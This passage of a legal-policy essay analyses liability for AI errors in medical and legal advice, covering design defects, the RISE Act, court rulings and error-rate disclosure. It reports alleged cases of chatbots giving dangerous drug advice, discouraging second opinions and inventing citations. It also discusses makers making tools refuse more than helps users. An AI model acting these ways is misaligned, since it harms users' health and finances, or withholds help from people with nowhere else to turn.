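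A missing licence does not prove carelessness either. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a New York chiropractor with no licence to practise medicine treated a woman who then became paralysed. The state's highest court held that his lack of a licence was not evidence of negligence, and that she had to show he lacked the skill or care of a qualified practitioner. New York's legislature later changed the rule, so an injured patient there can now use the missing licence as initial proof of negligence. The rule varies among other states. Even where a missing licence counts as initial proof of negligence, the claimant must still prove that the advice caused the harm.

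### From an error rate to a design defect

An error rate alone does not prove that a design is defective, because every tool has one. The claimant must also show a reasonable alternative design, and for AI advice the obvious alternatives are systems that decline to answer or refer the user to a professional.

Suppose 100,000 people a month (an invented figure) ask a chatbot how to cut down or stop a prescribed drug. The current design answers everyone. An alternative design sends users to the prescribing doctor whenever its checks suggest that stopping could be dangerous.

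| | Answers everyone | Refers risky cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 2,000 | 400 |
| Needless referrals | 0 | 10,000 |

The alternative design prevents 1,600 dangerous answers. If a needless appointment costs $100, the referrals cost $1 million, or $625 for each dangerous answer prevented. If one dangerous answer in 100 leads to an injury worth $1 million, the expected loss from each is $10,000, and the current design fails the Hand formula by a wide margin. It would pass only if fewer than one dangerous answer in 1,600 led to such an injury.

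The maker would also count the harm that referrals do. If one of the 10,000 people sent away gave up on getting help and suffered a $1 million injury, the cost of each prevented answer would double to $1,250, still far below $10,000. But if the drug were safe to stop, or users couldn't see a doctor, the costs could exceed the benefits. The claimant's best approach is therefore to propose a narrow alternative, such as one that covers only epilepsy medication. Stopping that medication can cause seizures, so almost nobody who asks how to do it should get a schedule without being told to involve a doctor, and few referrals would be needless.

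She must also show that the maker could have built the alternative at the time, and older versions of the same product can help her do so. Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose in May 2025 after allegedly following ChatGPT's advice. In their suit against OpenAI, his parents claim that an earlier version refused to answer questions about recreational drugs, and that this changed with GPT-4o, which was instructed to inform users without influencing them (PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*). If that is true, OpenAI can hardly claim that refusing was technically impossible.

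A claimant can also compare the system with other systems, since Wu and colleagues found that some make severe errors far more often than others. But she needs the rate of such errors on questions like hers, which usually only the maker has, and the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

Finally, she must show that the defect caused her injury. In the invented example, the alternative design removes 80% of the dangerous answers, so someone who received one would probably not have received it under that design. Demir's second check removed only 49% of wrong citations, so a client relying on that figure alone would just miss the usual threshold of more than 50%. Either claimant would have stronger evidence if she ran the original conversation through the alternative design. The claimant in the invented example must also show that she would have acted on a referral,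 which is hard for someone who had already rejected her doctor's advice.

California, where both medical suits are pending, makes this easier. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can win by proving that the design caused her injury, unless the maker then proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. She can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine*, one of the coordinated ChatGPT suits, make this second argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The argument may work for a chatbot that tells someone to hide a drug change from her doctors, which most people would recognise as dangerous. It works less well for a missed tumour, because ordinary consumers don't know how often scan readers miss tumours.

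### The makers' replies

OpenAI's main argument in *Nippon Life* is that users decide what to do with the answers. They agree in the terms of use not to treat ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice, and a Georgia court gave weight to similar warnings when it rejected a defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The argument is strong when applied to Dela Torre, because her lawyer had already told her in writing that the case was closed. It is weaker when the tool discourages the user from getting a second opinion, as the Wans and Winters allege. Nippon Life also complains that ChatGPT's abilities, including passing the bar exam, encourage people to trust it with legal work.

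A user's bad decision more often reduces an award than defeats the claim. The taskforce notes that in England the user's own fault can never eliminate liability. California reduces damages by the claimant's share of the fault, so a user found 40% at fault for her $1 million loss would be awarded $600,000.

Makers also argue that a general tool has too many uses for anyone to foresee them all. The taskforce partly agrees that the more general the AI, the more extreme the circumstances must be before its developer is liable for misuse. But it was discussing misuse by bad actors, not ordinary uses such as a patient asking about her symptoms. OpenAI made a better version of this argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It said it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

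Makers can foresee that people will ask their AI medical and legal questions. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. According to Nippon Life, OpenAI changed its policies in October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, and a maker that has banned a use can't plausibly say it didn't expect that use.

The makers' most serious objection is that liability could hurt people who have nobody else to ask. OpenAI told the Chicago court that ChatGPT improves access to justice. Two recent studies that Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Courts applying a design test should count what these users would lose if the tool refused to help them. But a person harmed by a refusal will rarely have a claim, because the law seldom makes anyone liable for declining to advise a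 stranger. A maker worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to make its tool refuse more often than is good for users.

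## The view that disclosing error rates should limit liability

Supporters of disclosure want to protect makers from lawsuits without pushing them to make their tools refuse more questions. They argue that if a maker tells users how often its tool fails, users can decide how far to trust it and should answer for that decision. The argument is strongest when users can act on the figure. A radiologist who knows that a tool misses one tumour in twenty can reread the riskiest scans, buy a better tool or do without one.

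Who discloses the error rate, and to whom, matters. When a tool's maker discloses it to a professional, the maker is trying to protect itself from liability, and the professional has the training to use the information. Clients who get the rate from a professional usually can't judge the tool's work, which is why they hired one. In both cases the client suffers the harm, even if only the professional saw the error rate.

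### What the RISE Act would require

The fullest attempt to write this view into law is the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025. It would protect AI makers that publish certain documents from civil suits over errors in professional use, while professionals would stay responsible for their advice. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) argues that makers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment.

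U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) limits the immunity to tools that a "learned professional" uses in serving a client. The professional must hold a licence, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgement when using tools. The bill would therefore not help OpenAI against Scott Winters or the Wans, who allege that ChatGPT advised patients directly. Its terms are also hard to apply to DERM, the skin-lesion tool that needs little human input. Oddly, a maker might lose its immunity because of a professional's carelessness. If a radiologist approved every result without thinking, a patient could argue that she was not exercising independent judgement and so was not acting as a learned professional.

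An "error" includes any false, misleading, fabricated or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. It also includes any failure at a task the product is presented as able to do. Read literally, the first half of this definition protects a maker that could have foreseen the harm but not one that couldn't. The second half would usually protect both, since a scan reader that misses a tumour has failed at its advertised task.

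To qualify, the maker must publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep them current. The model card describes the product's training data, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the hidden text it receives before a user types anything and any written principles used in training. The maker may redact trade secrets only if they have nothing to do with safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, typical failures and suitable uses.

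A firm that sells a legal research tool under its own name counts as a developer even if it rents the underlying model. It may not be able to publish the principles used to train that model, because only the model's maker has them.

The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A maker can also lose it by not updating its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material type of failure, but only if the missed update causes a later harm. Suppose a maker discovers on 1 March that its prescribing tool sometimes ignores penicillin allergies. A patient harmed on 20 March could sue only by showing that the maker was reckless, which might be possible with a flaw this dangerous. If the maker still hadn't updated its documents by 10 April, a patient harmed that day could sue under the ordinary rules, provided an update would have prevented the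 harm.

The bill would override state law, under which most claims against makers arise. It would still allow state claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation, and conduct outside professional use.

Congress has not passed the bill, which was meant to take effect on 1 December 2025. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as only introduced, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Other proposals, including the AI LEAD Act and the CLAIM Act, go in the opposite direction. The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

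### The case against the bill

Some of the bill's critics mainly want more disclosure. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, said his team had advised Lummis's office on the drafting and tentatively endorsed the result. He had three reservations (VentureBeat, 2025): a company could keep its specifications secret by accepting liability, thirty days could be too long in a crisis, and firms might redact too much by claiming trade secrets. The first is the least worrying for an injured client, because she could still sue a company that opted out.

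The bill requires surprisingly little disclosure about errors. The model card must contain "performance metrics", but the bill does not say which ones. The card need only be as rigorous as those of the maker's peers, so if every rival published only exam scores, the maker could do the same. A hospital that wanted the false omission rate for small tumours in patients like its own might not find it.

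More seriously, the bill removes a claim without replacing it. Suppose a maker could halve its tool's missed tumours, from 10 to 5 in every 10,000 scans, by adding a second check that costs ten cents a scan. Per 10,000 scans, the check would cost $1,000 and, at the earlier invented figure of $200,000 a miss, prevent $1 million of harm. Under ordinary American product law, leaving it out would probably be a design defect. Under the RISE Act, a maker that had published the right documents would be immune unless its decision was reckless. A patient whose tumour was missed could still sue the radiologist, but would get nothing if the radiologist had been careful.

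Defenders could answer that hospitals would see the published figures and buy the safer tool. That works well when the buyer bears the losses, but a careful hospital doesn't, so it has less reason to pay for fewer misses. Published error rates might change this by making it careless to buy the worse tool when a better one costs ten cents more, and the bill would then move some liability to hospitals. But that would only happen if makers measured errors in the same way, which the bill doesn't require.

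### Two rulings on warnings

A Georgia court considered the effect of a general warning in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case. In 2023, a journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. The summary falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as having embezzled the group's money. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that answers could be wrong, and within 90 minutes he had established that this one was. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

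*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order at length. The judge held that, partly because of the warnings, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact without checking it. She also found that OpenAI had not been negligent and that Walters, who admitted he had suffered no actual damage, could recover nothing.

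The ruling on negligence matters more for professional advice. According to the ABA Journal, Walters argued that a prudent person would not have released a system known to make things up. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every mistake no matter how hard it tried to avoid them. Walters had to show what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently, but he offered no evidence of this. He also did not try to rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading.

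So a claimant can't prove carelessness just by pointing to a published error rate. She must show that the maker left out a specific precaution, and evidence of that is now easier to find. A few months after the ruling, Kalai and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, published a paper arguing that the usual tests reward guessing.

The think tank AEI (2025) defends the outcome as sound policy because it encourages makers to warn users repeatedly and to work on reducing errors. Goldman's blog considers the lawsuit frivolous but doubts that the case settles much. It notes that if general disclaimers are enough, nobody could ever win a claim of this type, and that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts judge it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that the judge's reasoning will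 be harder to sustain as people come to trust AI more. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, but a patient who has had a hundred good answers from a chatbot will probably pay little attention to the notice under the text box.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice from its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The adjudicator called this "a remarkable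 submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

The correct information was one click away, but the adjudicator saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. This reasoning is a problem for firms that hope a link or notice will protect them. The adjudicator did not explain what precautions Air Canada should have taken, and seems to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer itself, much as Walters had asked the Georgia judge to do.

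Neither ruling binds other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It gave no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used, and it relied on contract terms it didn't supply. Still, the two results are compatible. Riehl was a journalist who doubted the answer and checked it, while Moffatt was a customer asking a company about its own rules, with no evidence of a warning. A person who asks a law firm's chatbot whether the firm's advice covers her problem is much closer to Moffatt's position.

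### Why a client can't sign away careful advice

A professional might go further than a warning and ask the client to agree in advance not to sue over AI errors. The law mostly prevents this. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to limit their liability for future malpractice unless the client has an independent lawyer when agreeing to the limit. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had required a patient to sign a release before admitting him. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the release because people who need medical care are in no position to bargain.

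Investment advisers face similar limits. Their clients can't waive the fiduciary duty, and the SEC said in 2019 that a clause limiting an adviser's liability to a retail client would rarely, if ever, be lawful. In January 2022 it fined Comprehensive Capital Management $50,000 over contracts that appeared to make the firm liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The contracts said clients might have other rights, but the SEC thought ordinary clients would still be misled into not making claims. In England, a business cannot exclude liability to consumers for failing to provide a service with reasonable care, or for negligently causing death or injury.

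Under these rules, disclosure plays a small role in malpractice cases. A professional is liable for the tool's errors only if she used it carelessly, and warning the client about them doesn't excuse carelessness. Disclosure matters mainly when it changes what the client is buying. American lawyers may agree to do less than a full job if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. A shop owner could pay $100 for a quick AI review of a small lease, knowing that nobody will check it, instead of $1,000 for a lawyer's full review. If the AI then misses a clause, she still got what she agreed to. Courts would probably not accept a similar agreement for reading a cancer scan.

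### When the advertised rate is wrong

Any scheme that relies on disclosure depends on honest reporting of error rates. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software to summarise patients' records for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company after his investigators concluded that its figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

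The company had recently announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the rate counted errors per summary, those summaries would contain fewer than about 54 severe errors. Such a claim is very hard to verify. Someone who checks *n* randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support "less than one per 100,000", reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. They would also need to agree on what "severe" means, and Pieces itself complained that the industry has no standard way of classifying hallucinations by risk.

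The five-year settlement requires Pieces to define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the figure, or else hire an independent auditor (Fox, *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*). Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and risks (HIPAA Journal). It paid no money, denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate (Healthcare Dive). The Attorney General did not announce what he thought the true rate was.

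The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, has brought similar cases. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC (2025) alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check its quality. The final order requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer without adequate evidence, which the FTC's *Decision and Order* defines as objective work by qualified people using methods the profession accepts as reliable. In letters to people who commented on the case, the FTC explained that the order covers misleading performance claims about any professional service.

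An accuracy figure can also mislead if the maker measured it on the wrong material. Workado advertised a tool as 98% accurate at telling AI writing from human writing. The FTC alleged that the tool's model had been trained only on academic text, and that independent testers found it 53% accurate on general content. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate on an even mix of human and AI writing.

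Regulators acted against all these companies over claims the companies had chosen to make. A company that published no accuracy figures would have given regulators less to attack, so enforcement alone may discourage makers from publishing them. This is a good argument for some kind of safe harbour, which would give makers a reason to publish.

### What clients have a right to know

Professionals must sometimes tell clients about AI, but usually only that they are using it. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 tells lawyers to consult clients when an AI tool's output will influence a significant decision in their case. In medicine, several states have passed specific laws:

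- **Texas.** Since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis have had to tell their patients and review the records it creates. A second statute, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in care or treatment by the date the treatment begins, except in emergencies.
- **California.** Since January 2025, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to say so and explain how to reach a person. They are exempt if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.
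- **Utah.** Under a 2024 law, amended in 2025, licensed professionals must disclose generative AI when a client deals with it directly in a high-risk exchange, such as one that provides personal medical, legal or financial advice.

None of these laws requires the professional to state an error rate. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to declare each system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but that duty does not apply yet, and the instructions go to the hospital, not the patient.

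The older doctrine of informed consent, which covers the risks of treatment as *Montgomery* does in England, could in theory go further. Some American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, while others require only what reasonable doctors usually disclose. Glenn Cohen, a law professor who helped create the 2019 liability grid, concluded in 2020 that existing doctrine would not usually make a doctor liable for failing to mention AI.

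The closest precedent on error rates is *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), in which a Wisconsin surgeon told a woman with a brain aneurysm that her operation carried about a 2% risk of death or serious harm, and exaggerated his experience. The operation left her partly paralysed. Her experts said the risk was much higher with such an inexperienced surgeon, and the state's Supreme Court held that the jury could hear the comparative figures. By analogy, a doctor who relies on a tool with an unusually high miss rate might have to tell the patient about that rate. But the ruling was unusual, and in 2013 Wisconsin's legislature replaced the patient-centred standard behind it with one based on what reasonable doctors disclose.

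A patient would also have to prove that knowing the error rate would have changed her decision. In the earlier example, the tool missed 5% of tumours and the radiologist working alone missed 15%. A patient who heard both figures would probably not have refused the tool, although she might have asked for a second reader.

### What a client can do with an average

An average error rate can hide large differences between questions. Suppose 90% of the questions people put to a legal chatbot are easy, and it gets 1% of those wrong. The other 10% are hard, and it gets 41% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is

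(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 41%) = 5%.

The published 5% is accurate, but it is wrong for everyone who uses the chatbot. Now suppose a wrong answer costs a client $4,000 and a lawyer would check the answer for $300, catching any mistake. A client who knows only the average expects to lose 5% of $4,000, or $200, so she sensibly skips the check. If the chatbot told her that her question was a hard one, she would expect to lose $1,640 and would pay for it. For 100 clients, the results are:

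| What the clients know | Checks they buy | Wrong answers they rely on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average error rate | 0 | 5 | $20,000 |
| Whether their own question is hard | 10 | 0.9 | $6,600 |

Disclosing the average error rate therefore leads clients to skip the checks that are most worth buying. A law that limited liability in return for disclosure would do more good if it required error rates for each type of question, or warnings on individual answers. Makers could often provide such warnings, for example by using the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested.

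Even a precise warning is of little use to a client who can't check the answer. A patient who learns that her scan was hard to interpret can't read it herself. If her hospital has no second radiologist, she can only accept the risk or go without the result. Someone who uses a chatbot because she can't afford a lawyer is in much the same position. A rule that makes these people bear the loss because they were warned treats them as if they chose the risk, when they had no real alternative.

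Large hospitals and law firms can do much more with an error rate. They can test the tool on their own cases, compare it with rivals, and have the maker promise compensation if it errs more often than stated. But they can already get all of this by contract, without a statute that also limits what their patients and clients can claim.

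## The view that AI should be judged against a competent professional

A published error rate means little without something to compare it with. A hospital can compare rival tools, but a patient is more likely to ask whether a doctor would have done better. Under the reasonable-error standard, a court would accept an AI system's error if a competent professional would make errors as often, or would have made an error in the same case. These two tests can produce opposite results for the same tool.

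### Abbott's reasonable computer

The law professor Ryan Abbott (2018) gives the fullest version of the idea in *The Reasonable Computer*. A person who injures someone usually pays only if she was careless, while the maker of a machine that causes the same injury may be strictly liable. Abbott argues that this difference discourages people from switching to the machine even when it is safer than the person.

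He illustrates the point with two vehicles that each drive ten billion miles. A human driver who kills one person per 100 million miles kills 100, and a computer that is ten times safer kills 10, for a total of 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer again lowers the total only to 101. Replacing the human driver with a second copy of the original computer lowers it to 20.

Under Abbott's rule, the maker must first prove that its system is safer on average than a person at a task a person could do. If it succeeds, the court ignores the system's design and judges what it did as if a person had done it. The maker is liable if a reasonable person would have avoided the error. A crane that tips over stays under strict liability, because no person could replace a crane. But an unmanned crane that drops a steel frame in the wrong place has done an operator's job badly, so Abbott would apply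 the standard for a human operator.

The maker can also lose this treatment. If it predicted one death per 200 million miles and claimants show that the real rate is one per 50 million, the maker is strictly liable again.

Abbott overstates the mismatch, because American tests for design defects already depend on what was reasonable. But a rule that required makers to pay for every error would create a real mismatch. In the earlier example of the scan reader, such a rule made the tool look more expensive than a radiologist who missed three times as many tumours.

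### Judging one tool by rate and by case

Suppose an AI tool and a competent professional each handle the same 10,000 cases. The tool errs in 200 and the professional in 400, including 50 in which both err.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional right | 9,450 | 150 | 9,600 |
| Professional wrong | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The AI easily meets the standard if it is judged by its error rate, which is 2% against the professional's 4%. If it is judged case by case, it fails in 150 cases that the professional would have got right. It also avoids 350 errors that she would have made, so using it leaves 200 fewer people harmed. The people in the 150 cases can go to court and show that a professional would have served them better, but the 350 people spared an error will probably never know it, so no judge will hear from them.

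If the professional took reasonable care throughout, she owes nothing for her 400 errors. A maker that had to pay for 150 would be worse off than she is, despite making half as many errors as she did. Abbott's second step would therefore bring back some of the penalty he wants to remove.

How much the maker owes depends on how a court words the question. One competent professional got those 150 cases right, but suppose that in 110 of them some other careful professionals would have made the same mistake as the AI. In *Penney*, the cervical smear case, the judge had to ask whether a careful screener *could* have missed what was on the slide. On that wording, the maker would pay only for the other 40.

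Legal scholars who write about self-driving cars have split in the same way. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, summarises two of them. Mark Geistfeld would impose no liability if a vehicle is at least twice as safe as human drivers, which is a test of rate. Bryant Walker Smith expects courts to ask whether a human driver or a comparable system could have done better in the same circumstances, which is a test of the case. Malpractice law also looks at the case, while the English rulings on artificial hips looked mainly at rates. The results for the tool in the example would be very different:

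| Rule | What the court examines | Errors the maker pays for, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Geistfeld's threshold | Whether the tool is at least twice as safe as people | None |
| English hip cases | Whether the tool fails more often than comparable tools | Probably none, if its rivals do no better |
| Abbott's proposal | The average first, then each error | 150 at most |
| Burton's infected blood ruling | Whether this answer was what the maker meant to supply | All 200, if each answer is a separate product |

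### Judging the people who build the tool

Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, thinks courts should look at the developers' conduct. In his view, comparing the machine with a person, or treating it as a defective object, distracts from how people chose its data, trained it and tested it.

*AI Malpractice* considers whether courts should judge AI developers by their profession's customary practice, as American courts traditionally judged doctors. Choi thinks a profession deserves this standard when uncertain science makes its work depend on judgement, bad outcomes are common even among competent practitioners, and society badly needs the service anyway.

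He considered AI developers a close case. They choose many settings by trial and error, and some errors are unavoidable because a model only approximates the world, though much of their work is routine. But in 2024 he did not think AI services were essential, so he preferred strict liability for the time being. He compared AI with early aviation. American law once treated flying as extremely dangerous and made operators pay for crashes regardless of fault, but relaxed this rule as flying became safer and more common. A Jotwell review of the article also supports strict liability in the near term.

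Choi's third condition is much closer to being met now that so many people ask ChatGPT about their health. If it is met, he would have courts move to customary practice, or to ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on standards. His *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, an essay from later in 2024, already leans toward this approach. Choi also points out there that strict liability gives developers a useful incentive only if they know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost.

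A standard based on industry custom could be lenient on developers. If the whole industry tunes its models to the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised for rewarding guesses, a model that guesses would meet the standard. Choi would still hold developers liable for obviously unacceptable practices, but guessing may not be obviously unacceptable. Sharma (2025) doubts that a new standard of care would reform AI development without self-governing professional bodies to support it.

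In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) treat the human standard as a minimum. They would judge the people and companies behind AI systems by objective standards, such as reasonable care, because the systems themselves have no intentions. In their view, nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a person with software. A firm that uses AI to manage clients' money as a fiduciary would owe them the same high duty as a human adviser.

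For hallucinations, however, Ayres and Balkin reject the comparison with a person. They discuss defamation, where the obvious comparison is with a careless journalist. The law expects journalists to investigate before they publish, but a language model predicts text instead of investigating. They would compare the model to a badly designed product and ask whether its makers chose the training data carefully, tested the model, filtered harmful output and kept updating it. Users would have to check the model's answers until hallucinations became rare enough to make relying on them reasonable.

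An AI model that invents a court case fails a case-by-case comparison with a competent lawyer, who may overlook a ruling but doesn't make one up by accident. The model could still pass a comparison of overall error rates if it overlooked far fewer real rulings than the lawyer did.

Some scholars doubt that one standard suits every use. Robinette quotes the abstract of a paper by Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the use and the type of harm.

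### The careful and competent driver

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a safety standard based on human drivers. It requires ministers to prepare safety principles aimed at ensuring that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. Ministers will use the principles to decide which vehicles may drive themselves, but the principles do not determine who pays after a crash.

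The Act combines the two tests. A vehicle is authorised on its general level of safety, but ministers can suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single traffic infraction. The company responsible for the vehicle must also ensure that it continues to meet the standard.

This part of the Act was not yet in force in June 2026, when ministers published draft principles. They took comments until 9 September and plan to put the final version to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

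The government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains the draft, explains why ministers chose the careful and competent driver from three standards suggested by the Law Commissions. The other two were a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault and the average driver. The chosen standard is higher than the average because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. This difference matters when companies quote crash statistics. Over 56.7 million miles in the United States, Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but the government treats this as a comparison with average drivers. Under the draft, data used for comparisons should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, pay attention and follow the rules.

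Examiners will look for behaviours in self-driving vehicles such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Ministers decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, because few self-driving vehicles operate in Britain, police collision records have gaps, and crash figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. The government expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers.

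The same method would work less well for advice, because a chatbot can sound like a careful professional while inventing its sources. But examiners could test some important behaviours, such as whether a tool asks about allergies before it suggests a drug, or refers questions it can't answer to someone else.

### Which professional, and which patients

Suppose the average professional errs in 400 of 10,000 cases, a careful one in 250 and the best specialist in 100. A tool that errs in 200 is more accurate than the average or careful professional but less accurate than the specialist. Malpractice law generally requires competence, not excellence, so the careful professional is the natural comparison. That standard is demanding when the user could not have afforded a professional, because her alternative was no advice at all. But if courts compared her chatbot with no advice, people with less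 money would be entitled only to worse advice.

Averages across patients cause a harder problem. Abbott imagines self-driving cars that have fewer collisions overall but hit white cars more often than human drivers do. He would still give the maker the benefit of the negligence test, as long as the collisions with white cars were not unusually harmful. In medicine the equivalent of a white car may be a group of patients whom the training data barely covered. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients belong to such a group:

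| | AI errors | Professional errors |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 other patients | 100 (1.1%) | 360 (4%) |
| 1,000 under-represented patients | 100 (10%) | 40 (4%) |
| All patients | 200 (2%) | 400 (4%) |

If only the overall rate counts, the tool passes even though the smaller group would do much better with a person. Abbott's second step gives that group some protection. In his example, software that is good at diagnosis but poor at finding lung cancer would probably lead to liability whenever it missed a cancer that a physician should have found. Under the British draft principles, self-driving vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

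A hospital could also send the 1,000 patients to a professional and use the tool for everyone else. This would result in 140 errors, fewer than with either the tool or the professional alone. A hospital that knew about the gap would find it hard to justify using the tool for everybody.

A hospital needs data to discover a gap between an AI tool's error rate and that of professionals. To have an 80% chance of showing that a 2% error rate is lower than a 4% one, a standard statistical test needs about 1,100 cases handled by the tool and as many handled by professionals. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, it needs about 23,500 of each, and the hospital would need that many for every patient group it wanted to check. The maker of a tool that makes rare but serious errors may therefore be unable to prove that the tool makes fewer errors than professionals, even if it does.

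### A standard that rises

Abbott expects that courts will eventually judge people against computers. Suppose a driver going 40 miles per hour hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. Under this standard, the driver would be liable if a self-driving car would have stopped within about 100 feet, even if a reasonable human driver could not have stopped in time. The standard would not apply if no such car existed or was available to her, if it cost too much, or if there was an overriding reason to have a human driver, such as a legal requirement.

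Abbott knows this sounds harsh, but he points out that negligence law has never accepted a person's best efforts as an excuse. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court held a man of limited intelligence to the standard of ordinary prudence. Abbott thinks that, compared with computers, everyone will be in that man's position.

Under this rule, the professional in the example could be liable for all 350 cases that the AI would have got right. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would instead ask whether she was careless to work without the tool. Abbott prefers to compare the results, because a computer can be safer in general but worse in a particular situation. If a human driver skids on black ice where a self-driving car would also have skidded, the driver should not be liable.

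Abbott proposes eventually judging computers against other computers too. If next year's tool errs in only 100 of the 10,000 cases, this year's will look poor even though it still makes fewer errors than people. He mentions the customary, the average and the safest technology as possible standards without choosing one. The safest-technology standard would expose every older tool to liability as soon as a safer one appeared. That would be stricter than the EU directive and the English hip litigation, neither of which treats a product as defective merely because a better one appears later.

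The human standard will also change. In tests by Wu and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than without it. Once competent professionals routinely use AI, comparing a tool with them will partly mean comparing it with other AI tools, or with itself.

### One error repeated across many clients

Suppose 1,000 clients each ask a different lawyer about the same filing deadline, and each lawyer independently has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. About ten clients would miss the deadline, and more than 20 would be very unusual. Now suppose all 1,000 lawyers rely on the same tool, which has a 1% chance of misreading the rule. There is then a 1% chance that all 1,000 clients miss the deadline, and otherwise none of them do.

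Both situations average ten missed deadlines, so a test based on rates treats them as equal. But in the second situation, an insurer must be able to pay 1,000 claims at once. A second opinion from another lawyer also gives the client no protection if that lawyer uses the same tool.

One advantage of shared errors is that a single correction protects every later client. A lawyer who discovers she has misread a deadline should correct the mistake and tell the affected clients. A maker that wants the law to treat its tool like a competent professional should do the same. The comparison might excuse the first few errors, but it can hardly excuse errors that happen after users have reported the fault. The duty Ayres and Balkin describe, to keep updating a system in response to new problems, supports the same conclusion.

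### Tools that take a professional's place

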